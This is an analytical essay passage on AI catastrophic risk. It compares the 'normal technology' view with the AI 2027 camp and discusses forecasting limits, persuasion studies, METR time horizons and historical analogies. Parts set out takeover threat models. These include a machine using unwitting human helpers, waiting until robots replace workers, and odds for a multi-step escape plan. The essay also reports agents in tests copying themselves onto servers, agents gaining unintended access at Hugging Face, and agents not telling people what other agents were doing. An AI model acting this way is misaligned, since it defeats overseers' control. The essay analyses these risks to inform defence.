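Some things are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Weather forecasts become useless after about 15 days because small errors grow. If an error doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would delay the same error by about ten doublings, or 20 days, and measuring it a million times more precisely by only about 40. If politics is similar, a huge increase in intelligence might add only a few weeks of foresight. But a strategist does not have to foresee everything. Sailors can cross oceans without predicting each gust of wind because they adjust the sails as they go. A machine that reacted faster than its opponents might even benefit from events that neither side expected.

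Useful data may also be scarce. Wars are rare and differ from one another, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organization knows is not written down. Still, people learn from the same few wars, and some people predict events much better than others. A 2015 study cited by Hindustan Times found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Unwritten knowledge is a better protection than the scarcity of wars, although companies give some of it away when they let AI agents sit in on meetings and read staff messages.

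New knowledge often requires experiments, which take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a program learned chess in a few hours by playing itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades, because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. A project that needed ten rounds of work, each with two weeks of thinking and two months in the laboratory, would take 25 months. Instant thinking would shorten it only to 20 months, but a scientist who chose better experiments and needed only three rounds could finish in seven and a half. A plan that relied on existing technology might need no experiments.

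AI also depends on human labour, so a machine that killed the people who run the power stations would soon stop working. This is a strong reason to doubt a sudden takeover by anything like present systems. It is a weaker protection against a machine that could wait until robots did the work. People can refuse to help a machine only if they know they are helping it. Criminals already hire couriers who don't know what they are carrying, and a machine with money could do the same. But each new helper might talk, and a long wait would give the overseers more time to notice the plan.

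Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic mainly because the overseers will have AI too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. Some institutions already use it. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a forecasting company, has worked for the British government. Such help could matter even if the defenders' AI were weaker than the attacker's. Under Elo's rating formula, a defending system rated 100 points below an attacker would still score 36% on average, and its owners would normally have far more money and computers.

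Defenders may also find weaknesses in a stronger opponent. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur at the board game Go, won 14 of 15 games against a program that plays better than any human champion. He used a trick that another program had discovered. The losing program could not learn from its defeats during the match, but a machine that dealt with an institution for years might learn from its own.

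Overseers who rely on an AI's advice may stop adding anything of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess a human working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. If overseers do the same, their safety depends on whether their AI is trustworthy and whether it shares the attacker's blind spots. Different models often make the same mistakes, and none of the July agents told a person what the others were doing.

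### From single tasks to institutions

An AI that is better than people at a task will not necessarily get its way with an institution, because much depends on how the institution makes decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of participants who first opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. If the AI talked separately to each member of a nine-person committee that opposed a request, and had the same rate of success, it would win over a majority about 45% of the time. A human who persuaded 30% of them would do so about 10% of the time, so majority voting would increase the AI's advantage. If the committee had to be unanimous, the AI would succeed only about once in 740 attempts. Real committee members also talk to one another and can ask for a second opinion.

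In the persuasion study, many hours of training did little for the debaters, but limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages removed its lead. Institutions can often set such limits even when they cannot make their staff any cleverer, but they have to know that the limits are needed and be willing to give up some of the speed they bought the AI for.

A plan to escape control would also depend on many steps going right. Suppose it has 20 steps, and the machine gets each one right 95% of the time, while the best human would manage 80%. The human would complete the whole plan about 1% of the time. The machine would complete it 36% of the time, far more often than any person, but it would still usually fail. If failure had no consequences and the machine could make five independent attempts, it would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

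The danger depends heavily on what people do after an AI tries to out-plan them and fails. No existing system has shown that it can keep an advantage over an organization that notices what it is doing and changes the rules, so superhuman strategy is still hypothetical. But organizations do not always respond. OpenAI, for example, let its test continue after the alert of 27 June.

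## Which of AI's features have been observed

Nobody has yet seen an AI system out-plan an organization that was trying to stop it, but people have seen each of the other proposed features in some form. The evidence comes in four grades. The best is behaviour *seen in ordinary use*, while customers do everyday work with AI. Next is behaviour *seen in tests*, where researchers choose the tasks and may switch off the safeguards. A feature nobody has seen is *extrapolated* if a measured trend would produce it if the trend continued, and *posited* if only an argument supports it.

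The grades rank the evidence for each feature, not how probable it is. A prediction can be more certain than an eyewitness report, as with the solar eclipse that astronomers expect in August 2045.

| Feature | Best evidence so far | Reason for the grade | What ruin would probably require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-propagation | Seen in tests | On instruction, models copied an AI system onto vulnerable servers | Copies that spread faster than people remove them (posited) |
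| Global coupling | Seen in ordinary use | Hundreds of millions of people rely on a few models and suppliers | Essential services everywhere that cannot run without AI (extrapolated at most) |
| Agency | Seen in ordinary use | Coding agents try another method when one fails, though the worst rule-breaking came in tests | A lasting aim that conflicts with human survival (posited) |
| Superhuman strategy | Posited | No system has kept its advantage over people who noticed it and changed the rules | A machine that can do this repeatedly (posited) |

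Each feature would have to become much stronger than anything people have seen before it could bring ruin.

### The case for treating AI as normal

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the most careful case that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They argue that today's AI is a tool, that its effects will take decades to spread, and that people can and should stay in control of it without drastic new policies.

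The prediction depends on how slowly people take up new tools. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* follow one example through its stages: researchers invent language models, companies turn them into code editors, individuals begin making simple apps, and society eventually adapts to software tailored to each person. Every stage brings delays. Electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own trials but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

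Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, thanks to better knowledge and tools. Similarly, a very capable AI system might have little power if nobody gave it money, passwords or machinery. People who fear superintelligence expect such a system to gain power anyway, so they concentrate on *alignment*, which means making its aims match human ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on keeping power away from it. The July attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this approach because the agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them, though the company eventually cut off that access.

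Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI with methods from ordinary engineering, including audits, alarms, switches that stop a machine when it leaves a safe range, and *least privilege*, the rule that each user gets only the access a job requires. They also expect organizations to catch dangerous systems early. If a robot told to get paper clips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. This works for a system that fails in its early tests. They accept that a system might instead behave well until it has power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that better AI will help to detect.

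### The reply and what both sides accept

Scott Alexander and his colleagues had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. In 2025 they responded to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that the boldest users, rather than the most careful, set the pace of adoption, and they cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor later cited an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Many of the others used AI for chores such as transcribing notes. The questions in the two surveys differed, so the results do not settle how quickly medicine is changing.

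Alexander's scenario needs only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly, so hospitals matter less to his argument than they first seem to. AI companies face few rules and know their own products well. He and his colleagues also doubt that the need for real-world practice sets a firm limit on how fast machines learn. Self-driving cars took two decades, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far less practice. They agree that audits and restricted access can control AI of roughly human ability, but they think these measures would do little against a much more capable AI.

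In a later post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that by "normal" they did not mean dull or predictable. They also wrote that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that releasing a technology does not ensure that people use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT's slower "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that machines able to replace most human workers would lead people to argue about whether the machines were conscious and had rights, which no earlier tool has done.

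The clarifications make the thesis harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, because the limits they describe lie outside the technology itself. But they do say that *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better successors that then do the same, would make the thesis more likely to be wrong.

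Members of both camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk in November 2025. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret, rapid gain in AI's abilities would be dangerous. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris.

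They also agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. All of them thought that if this happened within ten years, the result would not be normal. Three of them, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon. So the two camps largely agree about the AI that people have seen, but disagree about a hypothetical kind.

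One of the shared expectations, that AI before strong AGI would be unable to work on its own for long periods, already looks doubtful. Six months after the statement, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Writing in *AI as Normal Technology*, they complained that the supposedly single prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the project as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks.

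### How long a task AI can finish

METR, one of the organizations that investigated the July attack, has measured this ability since 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first estimate how long a human expert would need for each task in a large collection. They then give the tasks to an AI agent and fit a curve to its results. The curve has roughly this form:

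P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k).

P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human expert would need, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the agent's *50% time horizon*. An agent with a horizon of four hours and a k of 1 would complete 80% of one-hour tasks but only 20% of 16-hour ones. The hours measure human working time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

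METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that AI models' time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 109 days on an older set of tasks. The new tasks raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The models had not changed, so part of the apparent trend comes from the choice of tasks, though growth is rapid on either set.

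That spring, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A curve can locate the task length at which an agent starts to fail only if the agent fails often enough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a collection of about 230 tasks from about 80 families, few of them very long. If only five tasks took a person more than 16 hours, solving three of them instead of two would raise an agent's success rate on them from 40% to 60%. That one additional success could raise the estimated horizon by many hours.

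METR addressed this problem on 20 November with a longer and more varied set of tasks, introduced in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Going from a working week to a working year, which is about 50 times as long, takes between five and six doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach year-long tasks in about 20 months. At the slower average rate that METR measured for the period since 2019, one doubling every 196 days, it would take about three years.

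The new tasks also show where the trend may not apply. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can check answers in programming and mathematics, which lets developers train models intensively on these tasks and also makes the tasks easy to put in a test. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this has made the charts misleading. He reports that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than the charts predict, and that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October.

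The ability to complete longer tasks would make some dangers more serious, since an agent that can carry out a month-long project could also carry out a month-long attack while asking people for help less often. But METR's tasks do not include an opponent who notices the agent's plan and changes the rules. Planning against such an opponent probably requires the kind of judgment at which the models did worst, so the trend is weakest as evidence of superhuman strategy. A 50% success rate is also low for a plan with many steps, since an agent with a one-week horizon would complete ten week-long tasks in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. The ability to finish long projects also does not by itself make an agent a threat to civilization. Many people can finish year-long projects but pose no such threat because they have no wish to destroy it.

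METR has also looked for recursive self-improvement. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes their report. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. They also estimated that the use of AI explained about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that full self-improvement may be less than a year away.

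Doubling the speed of research is far from building a machine that improves itself without people. If AI made half of all research work instant and left the rest unchanged, research would go twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to take over 90% of the work, which would probably include the judgment that METR found lacking. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant. But the joint statement predicted that research would speed up "but not dramatically" before strong AGI. A doubling within a year is some evidence against that prediction, and it concerns the one development that Narayanan and Kapoor said would count against their view.

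### Dangers that nobody had seen

When Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, physicists had known about the neutron for only a year, and he could not name an element that would release two neutrons for each one it absorbed, so the danger was entirely hypothetical. He tested several elements over the next few years without success. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, to suggest withdrawing it. That same month, Hahn found that neutrons split uranium. This was the element Szilard had been looking for, and the danger had been real even when he was close to giving up on it.

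By 1974, bacteria carrying foreign genes already existed and could reproduce, so only the harm was hypothetical. When researchers later tried to cause the accident they most feared, they barely could. When Drexler wrote about grey goo in 1986, people knew from living cells that very small things can copy themselves, but nobody had built an assembler, and nobody has since.

These cases suggest that how much of a danger people have observed is a poor guide to whether the fear will come true. The case that began with the least evidence led to the atomic bomb, while the fear with the most laboratory evidence faded. Three cases are too few to estimate how often such fears come true, and people remember these partly because they turned out so differently. But they are enough to show that it is wrong to dismiss a danger just because no one has observed it, or to defend every unobserved danger by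 citing Szilard.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* when the true risk may be zero and research could determine whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor count catastrophic misalignment as speculative, but not nuclear war, because more observation would not tell us whether leaders will start one.

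Alexander and his colleagues call the distinction incoherent. They argue that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, and that unknown facts, such as what the Chinese government has decided about Taiwan, could sharply change estimates of its probability. They are right that the line is blurred, but it has some use because it separates questions that an experiment might answer from those that depend on future decisions. However, the distinction cannot justify ignoring a risk. Szilard's chain reaction was a speculative risk by this definition in 1933, because the behavior of uranium was already fixed. Alexander and his colleagues read the essay as advice to set such risks aside, though they admit it doesn't explicitly recommend this, but Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading goal.

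### Waiting too long and acting too soon

Anyone who waits for a predicted danger to appear may get the proof too late. Alexander and his colleagues cite a column from 3 March 2020 in which Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One extended the growth curve and expected a pandemic, while the other noted that most alarming forecasts fail and expected a milder outbreak, though it couldn't explain why the outbreak would be milder. If infections double every three days, a government that waits 15 days for certainty will face 32 times as many.

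People can also act on dangers that never occur. In 1910, after astronomers detected a poisonous gas in the tail of Halley's Comet, some people sealed their windows before the Earth passed by, but the gas was far too thin to harm anyone. Their mistake did little harm. Holding back a technology that could cure diseases would do much more, and could create dangers of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power to prevent something that may never happen. Their opponents fear that spreading AI widely would make a dangerous system impossible to contain.

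The better choice depends largely on whether a warning would come in time. Suppose that a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would do 1,000 units of harm, and that a precaution costing 5 units would prevent it. Acting now costs 5. If a clear warning would come in time nine times out of ten, waiting costs on average

0.1 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 10.45,

so it is better to act now. If the warning would come in time 99 times out of 100, waiting costs only about 1.5. The chance that the danger is real is the same in both cases. A person who thinks AI's dangers will develop slowly and visibly can therefore reasonably wait, even while giving them the same probability as somebody who wants to act today. This is why the secrecy of AI companies worries both camps.

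The example assumes that the precaution works and does no harm, which critics of strict controls deny. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he accepts their view of jobs but thinks AI's unexpected abilities justify extraordinary government action. In reply, they allow for precaution against harms that nobody has demonstrated, but say it needs a stronger justification, especially when a milder measure would help. They would rather spend on *resilience*, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, which is useful whether or not the worst fears come true.

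They also concede that slow diffusion offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to reform. The same applies to an AI system acting on its own. Stronger defences would help against both, but they would help least against a machine that could out-plan the defenders, and that is when waiting would be most dangerous.

### Old features in a new combination

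Most of the features on the list have precedents. Microbes copy themselves, banks and power grids spread failures, and companies pursue goals. Defenders of caution can answer that no earlier technology combined these features, and that each may weaken the defences that worked against the others. Administrators could stop the Morris worm because it used the same few routes everywhere, but an agent could look for new ones. Technicians could repair the damage from CrowdStrike's file because the file did nothing to stop them. Volkswagen's deception needed employees who might reveal it, whereas an AI system can work with copies of itself. Self-propagation and agency appeared together in the self-copying tests of May 2026.

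If AI is the only technology with a particular feature, that is weak evidence that it is more dangerous, and if it is unique only in combining several features, the evidence is weaker still. Suppose AI has four features, and each of four other technologies independently had a 50% chance of having each one. There would be about a 77% chance that none of the others had all four, so AI would probably be unique even if the features had nothing to do with danger. The argument's strength comes from the claim that the features reinforce one another, which gives a reason to expect more harm from the combination than from the features separately.

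The strong forms of the features might also never appear together. If each had an independent 30% chance of arriving, the chance of all four arriving would be less than 1%. But they are unlikely to be independent, since a system that could plan better than people would probably also be good at hiding copies and getting around obstacles. If a single advance brought all four, the chance could be as high as 30%. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns how closely these abilities depend on one another. Progress so far has been uneven, with rapid gains in programming and little improvement in judgment.

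Researchers could test part of the claim on a closed network. They could release an ordinary worm and a self-copying agent, have a team repair the machines, and count how many copies of each survived. If combining agency with copying matters as its proponents say, blocking one route of infection should nearly stop the worm but barely slow the agent. If both disappeared equally fast, the claim would lose much of its support. The researchers could then vary the number of agents, or let them leave notes for one another, to see whether agency and copying together did more than either alone.

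Such a test could not include superhuman strategy, because no existing system has it and building one for the test would create the danger being studied. The same difficulty prevents a full test of mirror bacteria. A reassuring result with today's agents would therefore be weak evidence about much stronger ones, and defenders of caution could always reply that the dangerous version is still to come. To make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance at what level of ability they expect copies to start surviving efforts to remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor hope to turn their testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system for thresholds of ability. Both camps said in the joint statement that they were working together on measurements that could show which of them is right.
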